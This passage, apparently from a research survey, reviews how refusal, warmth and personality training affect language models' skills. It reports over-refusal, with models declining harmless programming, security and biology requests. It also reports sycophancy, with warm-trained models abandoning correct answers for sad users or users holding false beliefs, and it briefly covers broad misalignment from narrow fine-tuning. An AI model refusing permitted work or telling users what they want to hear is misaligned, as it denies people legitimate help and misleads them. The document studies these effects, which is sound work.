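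Domingues and colleagues flag any fine-tune whose skill falls by more than 5 points while its misalignment rises, because incompetence can look like misalignment. On average, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B both meet this criterion. Ministral also had by far the largest misalignment shift, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Gemma lost almost as much skill, but its misalignment shift was less than half as large, which suggests that lost skill isn't the main cause.

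Two further checks support that conclusion. Across all the fine-tunes, the change in skill correlated only weakly with the shift in each of the four reference-based behaviours (−0.04 to −0.27). Models trained on bad answers shifted by an average of 0.261 on those behaviours, compared with −0.023 for their controls, and a 1.5-point difference in skill is too small to explain that gap.

The flag is still crude. It averages the three tests, leaving out any test on the subject of the training data. Models trained on wrong mathematics therefore have an average skill change of +0.2 points, even though their arithmetic collapsed. The flag also ignores coherence, so Qwen3-8B's average results wouldn't trigger it. When the flag is triggered, it shows that the result is ambiguous but not which explanation is right.

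The journal's peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, records a disagreement over the same distinction. A referee asked Betley and colleagues to compare their work with research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget things. They replied that unlearning research mostly aims to remove knowledge or capabilities "rather than propensities to use them". The referee answered that refusing a harmful request can itself be seen as a capability. Checking whether a simple reminder makes the model refuse again would be a better way to settle the question.

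## Refusal training and the reasoning of models that think before answering

Training on toxic comments and harmful advice made models behave worse, but developers usually train models to behave better, by giving them dangerous requests along with examples of how to decline them. This kind of value training has caused some of the largest recorded losses of technical skill. One reasoning model lost about half of its accuracy in mathematics and science after training on 1,000 short refusals. The losses were much smaller in later experiments that reworded the same refusals or used reinforcement learning.

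### The alignment tax in earlier chat models

Research on the alignment tax began before reasoning models existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues found that simple methods, such as prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, didn't reduce the performance of large models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that small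 models got worse on many tests after this kind of training, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights did as well or better.

These results are dated because the models answered without a long chain of thought. A reasoning model can also become less likely to work through a problem at length. The alignment tax in reasoning models is called the safety tax.

### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They updated all of the model's weights and made five passes over the data.

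They did this with two datasets, one at a time. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the chain of thought is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", and a polite refusal follows. In SafeChain, which comes from an earlier study, the chain of thought considers for several paragraphs what the user might want and what harm could result. The last column shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 new harmful prompts:

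| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 percentage points. The model scored below the original Qwen on all three tests, so it lost more accuracy than reasoning training had added. Training with SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful answers.

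The average makes the loss from SafeChain look more certain than it is. Nearly half of the loss comes from AIME, where the model solved 9 of 30 problems instead of 12. The drops on GPQA and MATH500 are about 1.4 and 2.2 standard errors. DirectRefusal's effects on those two tests are far too large to be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models of the same size on GPQA:

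| Model | GPQA: original | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal | Harmful answers: original | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 41.4% | 34.9% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's model by only 1 point, or two questions. It lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points without making the model any safer.

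By contrast, SafeChain reported, according to Huang and colleagues, that training on its data made models safer and improved some reasoning scores. But Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 of SafeChain's about 40,000 examples, and all 1,000 had harmful questions. The DeepSeek result also shows that the same 1,000 examples can cause almost no loss of reasoning ability in one model and a substantial loss in another.

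The study has no control fine-tune. A good control would train the model on 1,000 harmless questions, each paired with a one-sentence chain of thought and a short, helpful answer. If that model also lost 30 points, the refusals themselves would not be the cause.

### Learning to stop thinking

There is good reason to suspect the format of the training examples. A reasoning model writes a marker, then its chain of thought, then a second marker, then its answer. Before refusal training, s1.1-32B usually followed the first marker with a long exploration of the problem. In all 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, the same short sentence follows that marker, and the thinking then ends.

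Over five passes, the model trains on this pattern 5,000 times. Each update makes the model more likely to write the stock sentence and to stop thinking right after it. None of the examples contains a harmless question, so the data doesn't teach the model to limit this habit to harmful ones. When the model then gets a competition problem, it may think for only a line or two before guessing, or even refuse.

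s1.1-32B's habit of reasoning at length may also have been easy to overwrite, because the model learned it from only about 1,000 worked solutions, roughly the number of refusals it was later trained on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek trained its distilled model on about 800,000 examples, and that model still lost 15 points after training on DirectRefusal.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the datasets either. SafeChain contains much more text and took 47% longer to train on, yet it did less damage. Training on its long chains of thought at least keeps the model writing them, though it may shorten them somewhat. In one published example, Huang and colleagues asked for "the f word" in Spanish. The original model found the right word after reasoning at length. After training on SafeChain, the model didn't refuse, but it reasoned for about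 half as long and wrongly concluded that no such word exists.

If this account is right, much of the accuracy loss occurs because the model no longer reasons at length by default, though it could still solve the problems if it did. Huang and colleagues do not report testing this. Researchers could do so by preventing the model from ending its chain of thought for the first few thousand tokens and checking whether its accuracy recovers.

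### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, propose a different explanation. Refusal datasets usually contain text that people or other models wrote. Xie and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from the difference between this text and what the model itself would write.

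Their explanation fits how training works. An update pushes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is about ten times as strong when p is 1% (0.99) as when p is 90% (0.1). Unfamiliar wording therefore changes the weights more, even when the message is the same.

The remedy is to have the model rewrite the refusals before it is trained on them. Xie and colleagues gave the model each chain of thought with the instruction "Express this reasoning in your own words", and used a similar instruction for each final answer. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. They then trained the model on the result in the usual way.

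Before refusal training, s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The training used DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples, R1-ACT and STAR-1. R1-ACT's chains of thought have a fixed three-step structure, while STAR-1's are longer and apply a written policy.

| Training data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten | Safety: original text | Safety: rewritten |
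|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

With the original DirectRefusal text, the model's GPQA score fell to 25.8%, about what it would get by guessing, and its MATH500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Rewriting the text brought MATH500 back to 65.6%. Safety barely changed on average, although the safety score on disguised harmful requests fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

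Most of the loss was therefore avoidable, since the model learned to refuse the same requests either way. But the gap in wording may not be the main cause. Rewriting helped greatly with the two datasets that have rigid formats but only slightly with STAR-1, whose chains of thought were already long and varied. The rewriting probably turned 1,000 copies of one sentence into many different chains of thought, which would also weaken the model's tendency to stop early. Experiments that varied wording and length separately could distinguish these explanations.

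Xie and colleagues also measured how similar the trained models' answers to MATH500 problems were to the original model's. As they increased the number of unmodified refusals from 100 to 600, similarity fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. With 600 examples, raising the share of refusals that were rewritten from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The correlation between similarity and accuracy is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that gets a problem wrong will write a different answer from one that gets it right. The accuracy of the model trained on 600 unmodified refusals also differs between the two experiments, at 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The experiments may have used different tests, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

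The method also worked on s1.1-32B. Its average score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal text, but only to 60.1% with the rewritten version. After training on the original text, its score on the grade-school problems in GSM8K fell from 94.1% to 58.1%, yet it still solved 74.4% of the competition problems in MATH500. A model that can solve competition problems hasn't forgotten grade-school mathematics, which supports the idea that the training changed its disposition. It may have refused some of the easy problems, stopped too early or given answers in a form that the scoring program missed. Xie and colleagues' account of the smaller model implies that it gave stock refusals to some mathematics problems, but they don't report how many.

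The size of the drop in reasoning performance is uncertain even for one model and one dataset. Huang et al. and Xie et al. both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate. GPQA scores fell to about 35% in both studies, but MATH500 scores fell to 48.8% in Huang et al. and only to 74.4% in Xie et al.

The absolute scores may also be unreliable because Xie and colleagues cut off each response at 5,000 tokens, including the chain of thought, which lowers the scores of models that reason at length. The limit may understate the original model's skill, and therefore how much it lost through refusal training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any refusal training, while the ordinary Qwen model it came from scored 57.4%. Reasoning training is unlikely to have halved the model's knowledge, so the test may have missed correct answers.

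Their best result came from a memory-saving form of LoRA. Training on the rewritten refusals raised safety to 98.7% and left the average reasoning score at 59.2%, slightly above its starting point. The comparison with unmodified refusals is suspicious, because the model trained on them has exactly the same scores as the untrained one on three of the four safety tests and two of the four reasoning tests. Either the training did almost nothing or some of the figures are wrong.

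### Refusal training by reinforcement learning

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, which a large developer might not use. DeepSeek's report on R1, as quoted by Huang and colleagues, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". Because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies, the gap in wording that Xie and colleagues describe should be smaller from the start.

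*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely, tested on DeepSeek's reasoning models. Supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples first teaches the model to assess whether a request is safe. Reinforcement learning then trains it on a mix of harmful requests and mathematics, code and general problems. On harmful requests, GPT-4o rewards the model for recognising the danger, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two consistent, and offering safe advice.

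The method also includes a safeguard against updates that improve safety at the expense of reasoning. At each step, it calculates one direction of change for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that opposes the reasoning update:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a reasoning update of (1, 0) and a safety update of (−0.5, 1). The safety update would undo half of the reasoning update, so the method would change the safety update to (0, 1). This prevents a direct conflict when steps are very small. Real steps are larger, and Sun and colleagues prove only that the remaining loss has an upper limit. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training mix.

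The next table gives average scores on two mathematics tests, two coding tests and a knowledge test. The plain reinforcement learning column is for a method that rewards replies only for being safe.

| Model size | Original | Fine-tuned on STAR-1 | Plain reinforcement learning | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.9% | 43.5% | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.5% | 61.7% | 64.8% |
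| 14 billion | 73.3% | 68.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% |

On average, SAVeR² barely reduced capability, while the 7-billion-weight model's safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. Sun and colleagues' claim that it effectively eliminates the safety tax is a little too strong. The same model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. That drop looks like ten problems out of 166 and could be chance. They also trained the full R1, with 671 billion weights, but report only a knowledge test, MMLU, for it. Its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, about three standard errors if they used all of the test's roughly 14,000 questions.

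The extra practice in mathematics and code could also be masking a loss from refusal training. When Sun and colleagues left that practice out for the 7-billion-weight model, it scored 90.6% on MATH500, compared with 92.8% originally, and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that refusal training does reduce coding ability, though far less than the collapse seen with DirectRefusal.

Reinforcement learning only partly explains the small losses. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by only 4 points, but in Xie and colleagues' experiment, training on the same dataset lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points. The tests differed, but so did the models, and DeepSeek's had learned to reason from far more examples.

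### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Refusal training can also lower technical performance by making a model decline harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a child process, which just means stopping a running program. The model still has the skill but declines to use it, as when DeepSeek-R1 refuses to write code for Falun Gong.

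Refusal training can easily make small models refuse harmless requests. The model s1.1-7B originally answered all the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, but only half of them after training on DirectRefusal. It answered 81.2% after training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, but only 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples from that dataset. Those ten examples were enough to raise its safety score to 88.4%, so Xie and colleagues conclude that refusal needs very little training data. Learning when not to refuse seems to need more. SAVeR² made a model refuse 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 4.7%, and adding harmless examples to its training reduced the refusal rate only to 22.3%.

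Widely used models rarely refuse ordinary programming work. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models and found one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to solvable coding requests. When a request was impossible, such as one that depended on something that didn't exist, the models wrote baseless code 54% of the time and refused only 31% of the time. *SkillShield* (2026) gave six models 731 harmless software tasks under five existing security defences, and none refused any task on safety grounds. Some additional security instructions did cause refusals, in one case on 16.3% of the tasks, without any change to the models' weights.

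Refusals are much more common in computer security, where defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The two groups may have contained different tasks, so the words alone may not explain the gap.

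Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, and 13.7% of the same requests with that statement removed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them.

*Permission Denied* (2026) gives a better idea of how much safety refusals reduce current models' performance. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With no restrictions on the agents, safety refusals led to failure in 18 of 1,335 attempts (1.3%) by the five affected models. The worst-affected model lost at most 2.2 percentage points. The other seven models had no safety refusals.

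Across all the settings in the study, the 98 refusals fell on just 16 tasks, including one about protein design and one about breaking a cipher. A programmer who never works on such subjects would rarely encounter refusals, but a security specialist might encounter them every day. The software around the model also affects whether a refusal ends the attempt. OpenAI's coding tool automatically retried GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked requests, and 25 of its 43 affected attempts continued, 23 of them successfully, whereas every refusal by a Claude model ended the attempt.

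Over-refusal can be far more severe in technical fields other than programming. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts 91.7% of the time. The benchmark had only 12 such prompts, each asked five times, so the exact figure matters less than the contrast with ordinary programming.

### What developers report about current models

Many refusals by current models come from filters that are separate from the model itself. For example, OpenAI screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol for cybersecurity risks. Filters can make a product less useful, but they don't change the model's weights, so the lost usefulness isn't a side effect of value training.

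Anthropic's figures for two versions of one model show how much such filters lower benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whereas Claude Mythos 5 does not. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card in jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, the model scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the safeguards and 88% without them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repairs, it scores 95% with them and 95.5% without.

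Davidovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the older model stepped in on 20.9% of Terminal-Bench attempts. If those attempts account for the whole 3.7-point difference, the success rate on them fell by about 18 points. Other tasks trigger the safeguards less often. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model stepped in on about 8% of tasks in a general index of economically useful work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of users' sessions didn't involve the older model.

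These comparisons can't show a safety tax because both versions had the same training. Measuring one would require scores for the same model before and after refusal training, with the filters off both times.

Developers' reports show that they are still adjusting which requests their models refuse. Anthropic reports that in tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that are less restrictive than Fable 5's. They block the same kinds of risky exchange but now allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

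## Warm personas and other trained personality traits

Companies also train models to have personality traits such as friendliness, curiosity or formality. The best-documented harm comes from training for warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. On factual questions, the warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals, and 12 points more often when the user was sad. Their arithmetic scores hardly changed, and four of the five also kept about the same general knowledge scores. Researchers who ran a later study with a different control dispute how much of the loss of accuracy comes from warmth itself. Training for other personality traits has had effects ranging from negligible to very large.

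### Rewriting real conversations

The training data came from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, balanced across several kinds of request, including factual, creative and technical ones. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and checked this by comparing 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

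They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warm replies. An automatic measure of warmth rose steeply during the first two passes over the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions), plus 125 on disinformation and conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Each question also appeared in versions where the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. In half of all versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

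The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The table shows how the gap between warm and original models changed with what the user added:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 pp |
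| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 pp |
| Any statement about the relationship | 6.6 pp |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 pp |
| Any emotion | 8.9 pp |
| Sadness | 11.9 pp |
| A false belief | 11.0 pp |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 pp |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap was 6.8 points when the user added neither a belief nor an emotion.

### How 7 points became "10 to 30"

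The abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the averages above are below 10 points and none exceeds 12.1, so that range can only describe particular models in particular conditions. The models differed a lot. In a chart of results by context, the scale runs to 25 points of lost accuracy for Qwen-32b but only to about 6 for GPT-4o.

The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which describes a relative increase rather than one in percentage points. But the average relative increase across the four tasks was 60%, partly because the original models made few errors on some of them. The best single figure for the effect of warmth training on an ordinary question is 7.4 percentage points.

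### Why the models probably still knew the answers

All five warm models scored about as well as the originals on GSM8K. Four also did so on MMLU, but Llama-8b's score fell by 8.6 percentage points.

Some of that loss may come from formatting. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the required answer format. Ibrahim and colleagues scored MMLU with a program that searches for the answer in the model's text, which can miss a correct answer in a chatty reply. But small models may lose some knowledge too. Cheung and Yang trained four of them on warm replies designed to calm hostile users, and all four lost 1.5 to 3.9 points on MMLU, though this test had no neutral control.

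The pattern of errors is better evidence of a change of disposition. The gap in errors between the warm and original models was more than twice as large with sad users as with deferential ones, whereas a model that had forgotten a fact would get the question wrong whatever the user's mood. Both kinds of model also made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models' errors rose further, which means they abandoned more answers they would otherwise have got right.

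In one example from the press release, a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered that they were, while the warm model replied that opinions differ. Two passes over friendly conversations are very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of the landings.

This doesn't rule out some loss of knowledge. Warm models also made more errors on plain questions with no emotion or false belief, and MMLU and GSM8K don't cover the same facts as the main tests. A more direct check would be to ask the warm models the same questions but instruct them to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested a similar instruction on eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. All eight became less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), but seven also became more likely to respond too coldly. These were ordinary commercial models,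 so the result shows that a prompt can reduce sycophancy, but not whether it would undo warmth training.

### Cold training and the other controls

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer replies tended to be more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training hadn't simply broken their safeguards.

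Prompting models to be warm, without training them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. When the user stated a false belief, the prompt lowered Qwen-32b's score by up to 14 points and Llama-70b's by up to 12. As with political personas, a drop caused by a prompt can't be a loss of capability.

The most important control was cold training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the context, the cold models' error rates rose by up to 3 percentage points or fell by up to 13. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

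The authors acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Directness could itself help with factual questions, and Llama-70b did improve after cold training. If so, part of the gap between the warm and cold models comes from gains in the cold models rather than losses in the warm ones. GPT-4o's cold version also trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version, because cold training was less stable, so it may have changed less for that reason alone. The obvious missing control is a model trained on the original, unrewritten replies.

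### A reply that trained on the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. One copy of each model trained on the original replies and another on replies rewritten with the warmth prompt from the earlier study. These are the average scores of the three models:

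| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| HumanEval | 60.7% | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| MedQA | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Both kinds of training lowered every average, and the warm replies did no more damage than the originals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. Training on unusual material can lower test scores even without a persona. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on data about human thought and behaviour, and six of them got significantly worse at GSM8K. The losses ranged from 25 points in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 12 points in one with 14 billion.

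Alternatively, the replies may have been poor examples. They were collected in 2023, and Qwen3-8B is much newer than the ChatGPT of that time. Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score fell from 76% to 63% after training on either set of replies, which might mean that it learned to write code more like an older chatbot.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On TriviaQA, for example, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower than the versions trained on the original replies, while DeepSeek's scored 9 points higher. Llama's arithmetic results are particularly hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, it solved only 39% of the GSM8K problems, but 64.6% when prompted to be warm. A prompt about tone can't have taught it arithmetic, so the 39% score probably understates its ability.

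These results weaken the case that warmth caused the 7-point loss on plain questions, but they don't explain the cold models in the earlier study, which should also have got worse if the conversations themselves caused the loss. The two studies also differ in amount of training data, model size and question format, since Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA.

In their reply, Shi and colleagues also didn't test the conditions where warmth seemed to matter most. They added emotional statements to questions, but not when testing the models trained on the original replies. Their sycophancy test couldn't show much of an increase either, because the three models resisted the user's opinion only 4% to 6% of the time even before training.

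In a further experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples, mostly of the same kinds of task as the tests. When all the answers were warm, arithmetic scores fell by 4 points at most, but the models lost between 9 and 23 points on a 125-question test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the tone varied by subject, with direct answers for mathematics and warm ones only for emotional support, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. Warmth therefore seems compatible with good arithmetic if the training includes arithmetic, but it may still make a model more likely to contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

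### Big Five traits and reasoning scores

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models to show a high or low level of each trait. They produced 100,000 short dialogues using models trained on Facebook posts by people who had taken personality tests.

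They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these dialogues in two ways, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies and makes the model more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one. For a highly conscientious model, for instance, the rejected reply showed low conscientiousness. The table shows average scores across five areas: social reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness, common sense and general knowledge. The original model scored 54.5%.

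| Trait | Fine-tuned, high | Fine-tuned, low | DPO, high | DPO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.5% | 58.9% | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 60.9% | 56.9% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| Extraversion | 60.0% | 61.1% | 47.5% | 60.2% |
| Agreeableness | 60.4% | 57.2% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Neuroticism | 58.7% | 61.2% | 36.9% | 57.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism are associated with better reasoning, and that openness makes no clear difference. They note that this partly matches research on people. The table supports their conclusions about conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, but whether high or low agreeableness is associated with better reasoning depends on the training method.

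The largest effect was in mathematics, where the highly neurotic DPO model scored 22.1% and its calm counterpart 62.5%. Training may not be the main reason, because the test prompts also told each trained model which trait to display and how strongly. The same kind of instruction lowered the untrained model's mathematics score from 59.8% to 29.1%. So the neurotic model could probably still do most of the mathematics when it wasn't playing an anxious character. The fine-tuned version, however, scored 59.4% in the same role.

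All ten fine-tuned models beat the original, mostly because their common-sense scores rose from 53.7% to between 73% and 80%. Fine-tuning may only have led the models to answer in a form the scoring program could read, since made-up small talk is unlikely to have taught a 70-billion-parameter model that much common sense.

Later findings are only partly consistent with this. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), prompting models to be less conscientious substantially lowered MMLU scores in all three models tested. Prompting them to be highly extraverted made them less honest about facts but hardly affected their general knowledge, which resembles the result for warmth.

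*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found the opposite effect for two traits. It changed the models' internal activity while they were answering, without training them or describing a character. Ministral-8B scored 67.9% on MMLU when steered towards high conscientiousness and 71.1% when steered towards low conscientiousness. For agreeableness, the scores were 67.5% (high) and 73.8% (low). Gemma-3-4B showed smaller differences in the same directions. A trait such as agreeableness therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on skill, and the method of producing the trait matters at least as much as the trait itself.

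### Character training with little measured cost

Character training tries to give a model a whole personality, including values, instead of a single trait. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an openly available method for this in *Open Character Training*. They described each character in roughly ten first-person statements and had a larger model play that character in conversation. They used DPO to train three small models to prefer the larger model's replies to their own, then trained each small model further on its own writing about its new character.

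They tested three of their eleven characters on five standard benchmarks. On MMLU, the two benign characters, one loving and the other devoted to human flourishing, changed scores by −3.3 to +0.3 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with both benign characters, several times the standard error, while gaining more than 10 on a test of common sense. Llama and Gemma showed no comparable loss on TruthfulQA. The paper describes the effect on general capabilities as little to none, which doesn't fit Qwen's results on those two tests.

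Training on a malicious character lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores much more, by 13.5 points on MMLU and 17.3 on science questions. These drops may be an intended result of the training, since the character is described as giving plausible but misleading information. MMLU includes some multiple-choice questions on mathematics and computer science, but none of the five benchmarks requires a model to write out a calculation or a program.

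Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did test both after training Qwen2.5-7B to be empathetic, in *RLVER*. They used reinforcement learning, with a simulated user whose mood at the end of the conversation served as the reward. The model's score for emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 in the most successful of four versions. These are its scores on technical tests:

| Test | Before | Most empathetic version | Range of all four versions |
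|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8% | 76.6% | 75.2% to 77.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.0% to 33.3% |
| IFEval | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% to 72.3% |

All four versions did slightly worse at mathematics and slightly better at code, but the mathematics losses could easily be chance, because the standard error on MATH500 is about 1.9 points. Empathy therefore rose a lot with no clear loss of technical skill. However, the warm models in the Nature study also kept their arithmetic scores, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their model had become more willing to accept a user's mistakes.

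A newer experiment found even smaller changes. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four small models towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (values and relationships), two categories from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. They compared each trained model with its original on GSM8K, easy science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. Of the 24 score changes, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points, and the largest was a loss of 2.25.

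The training still affected the models' judgement. When asked what an indirect reply to a question meant, the original Llama 3.2 3B called 23.9% of replies unclear. The Thinking version called 2.7% unclear, and the Feeling version 72.4%. But training changed the models' answers to the personality questionnaire much less than a prompt did. In one model, training raised the share of Feeling answers from 47.8% to 56.5%, while a prompt raised it to 95.7%. Stronger training might have reduced technical competence more.

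Most of these studies trained each model once per persona and had no matched control. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) avoided both problems in *When AI Says It Feels*. They used reinforcement learning to make five small models talk as if they had feelings, intentions and a wish to go on existing. For the control, they reversed the reward, which made the models more machine-like. They trained both versions of each model with five random seeds, for 50 runs in total.

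The human-like models differed from the machine-like ones by less than 1 point on a broad set of reasoning tasks. On IFEval, only the smallest model showed a clear loss, of 1.7 points. TruthfulQA scores were lower in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. These differences are small but well outside the variation between seeds.

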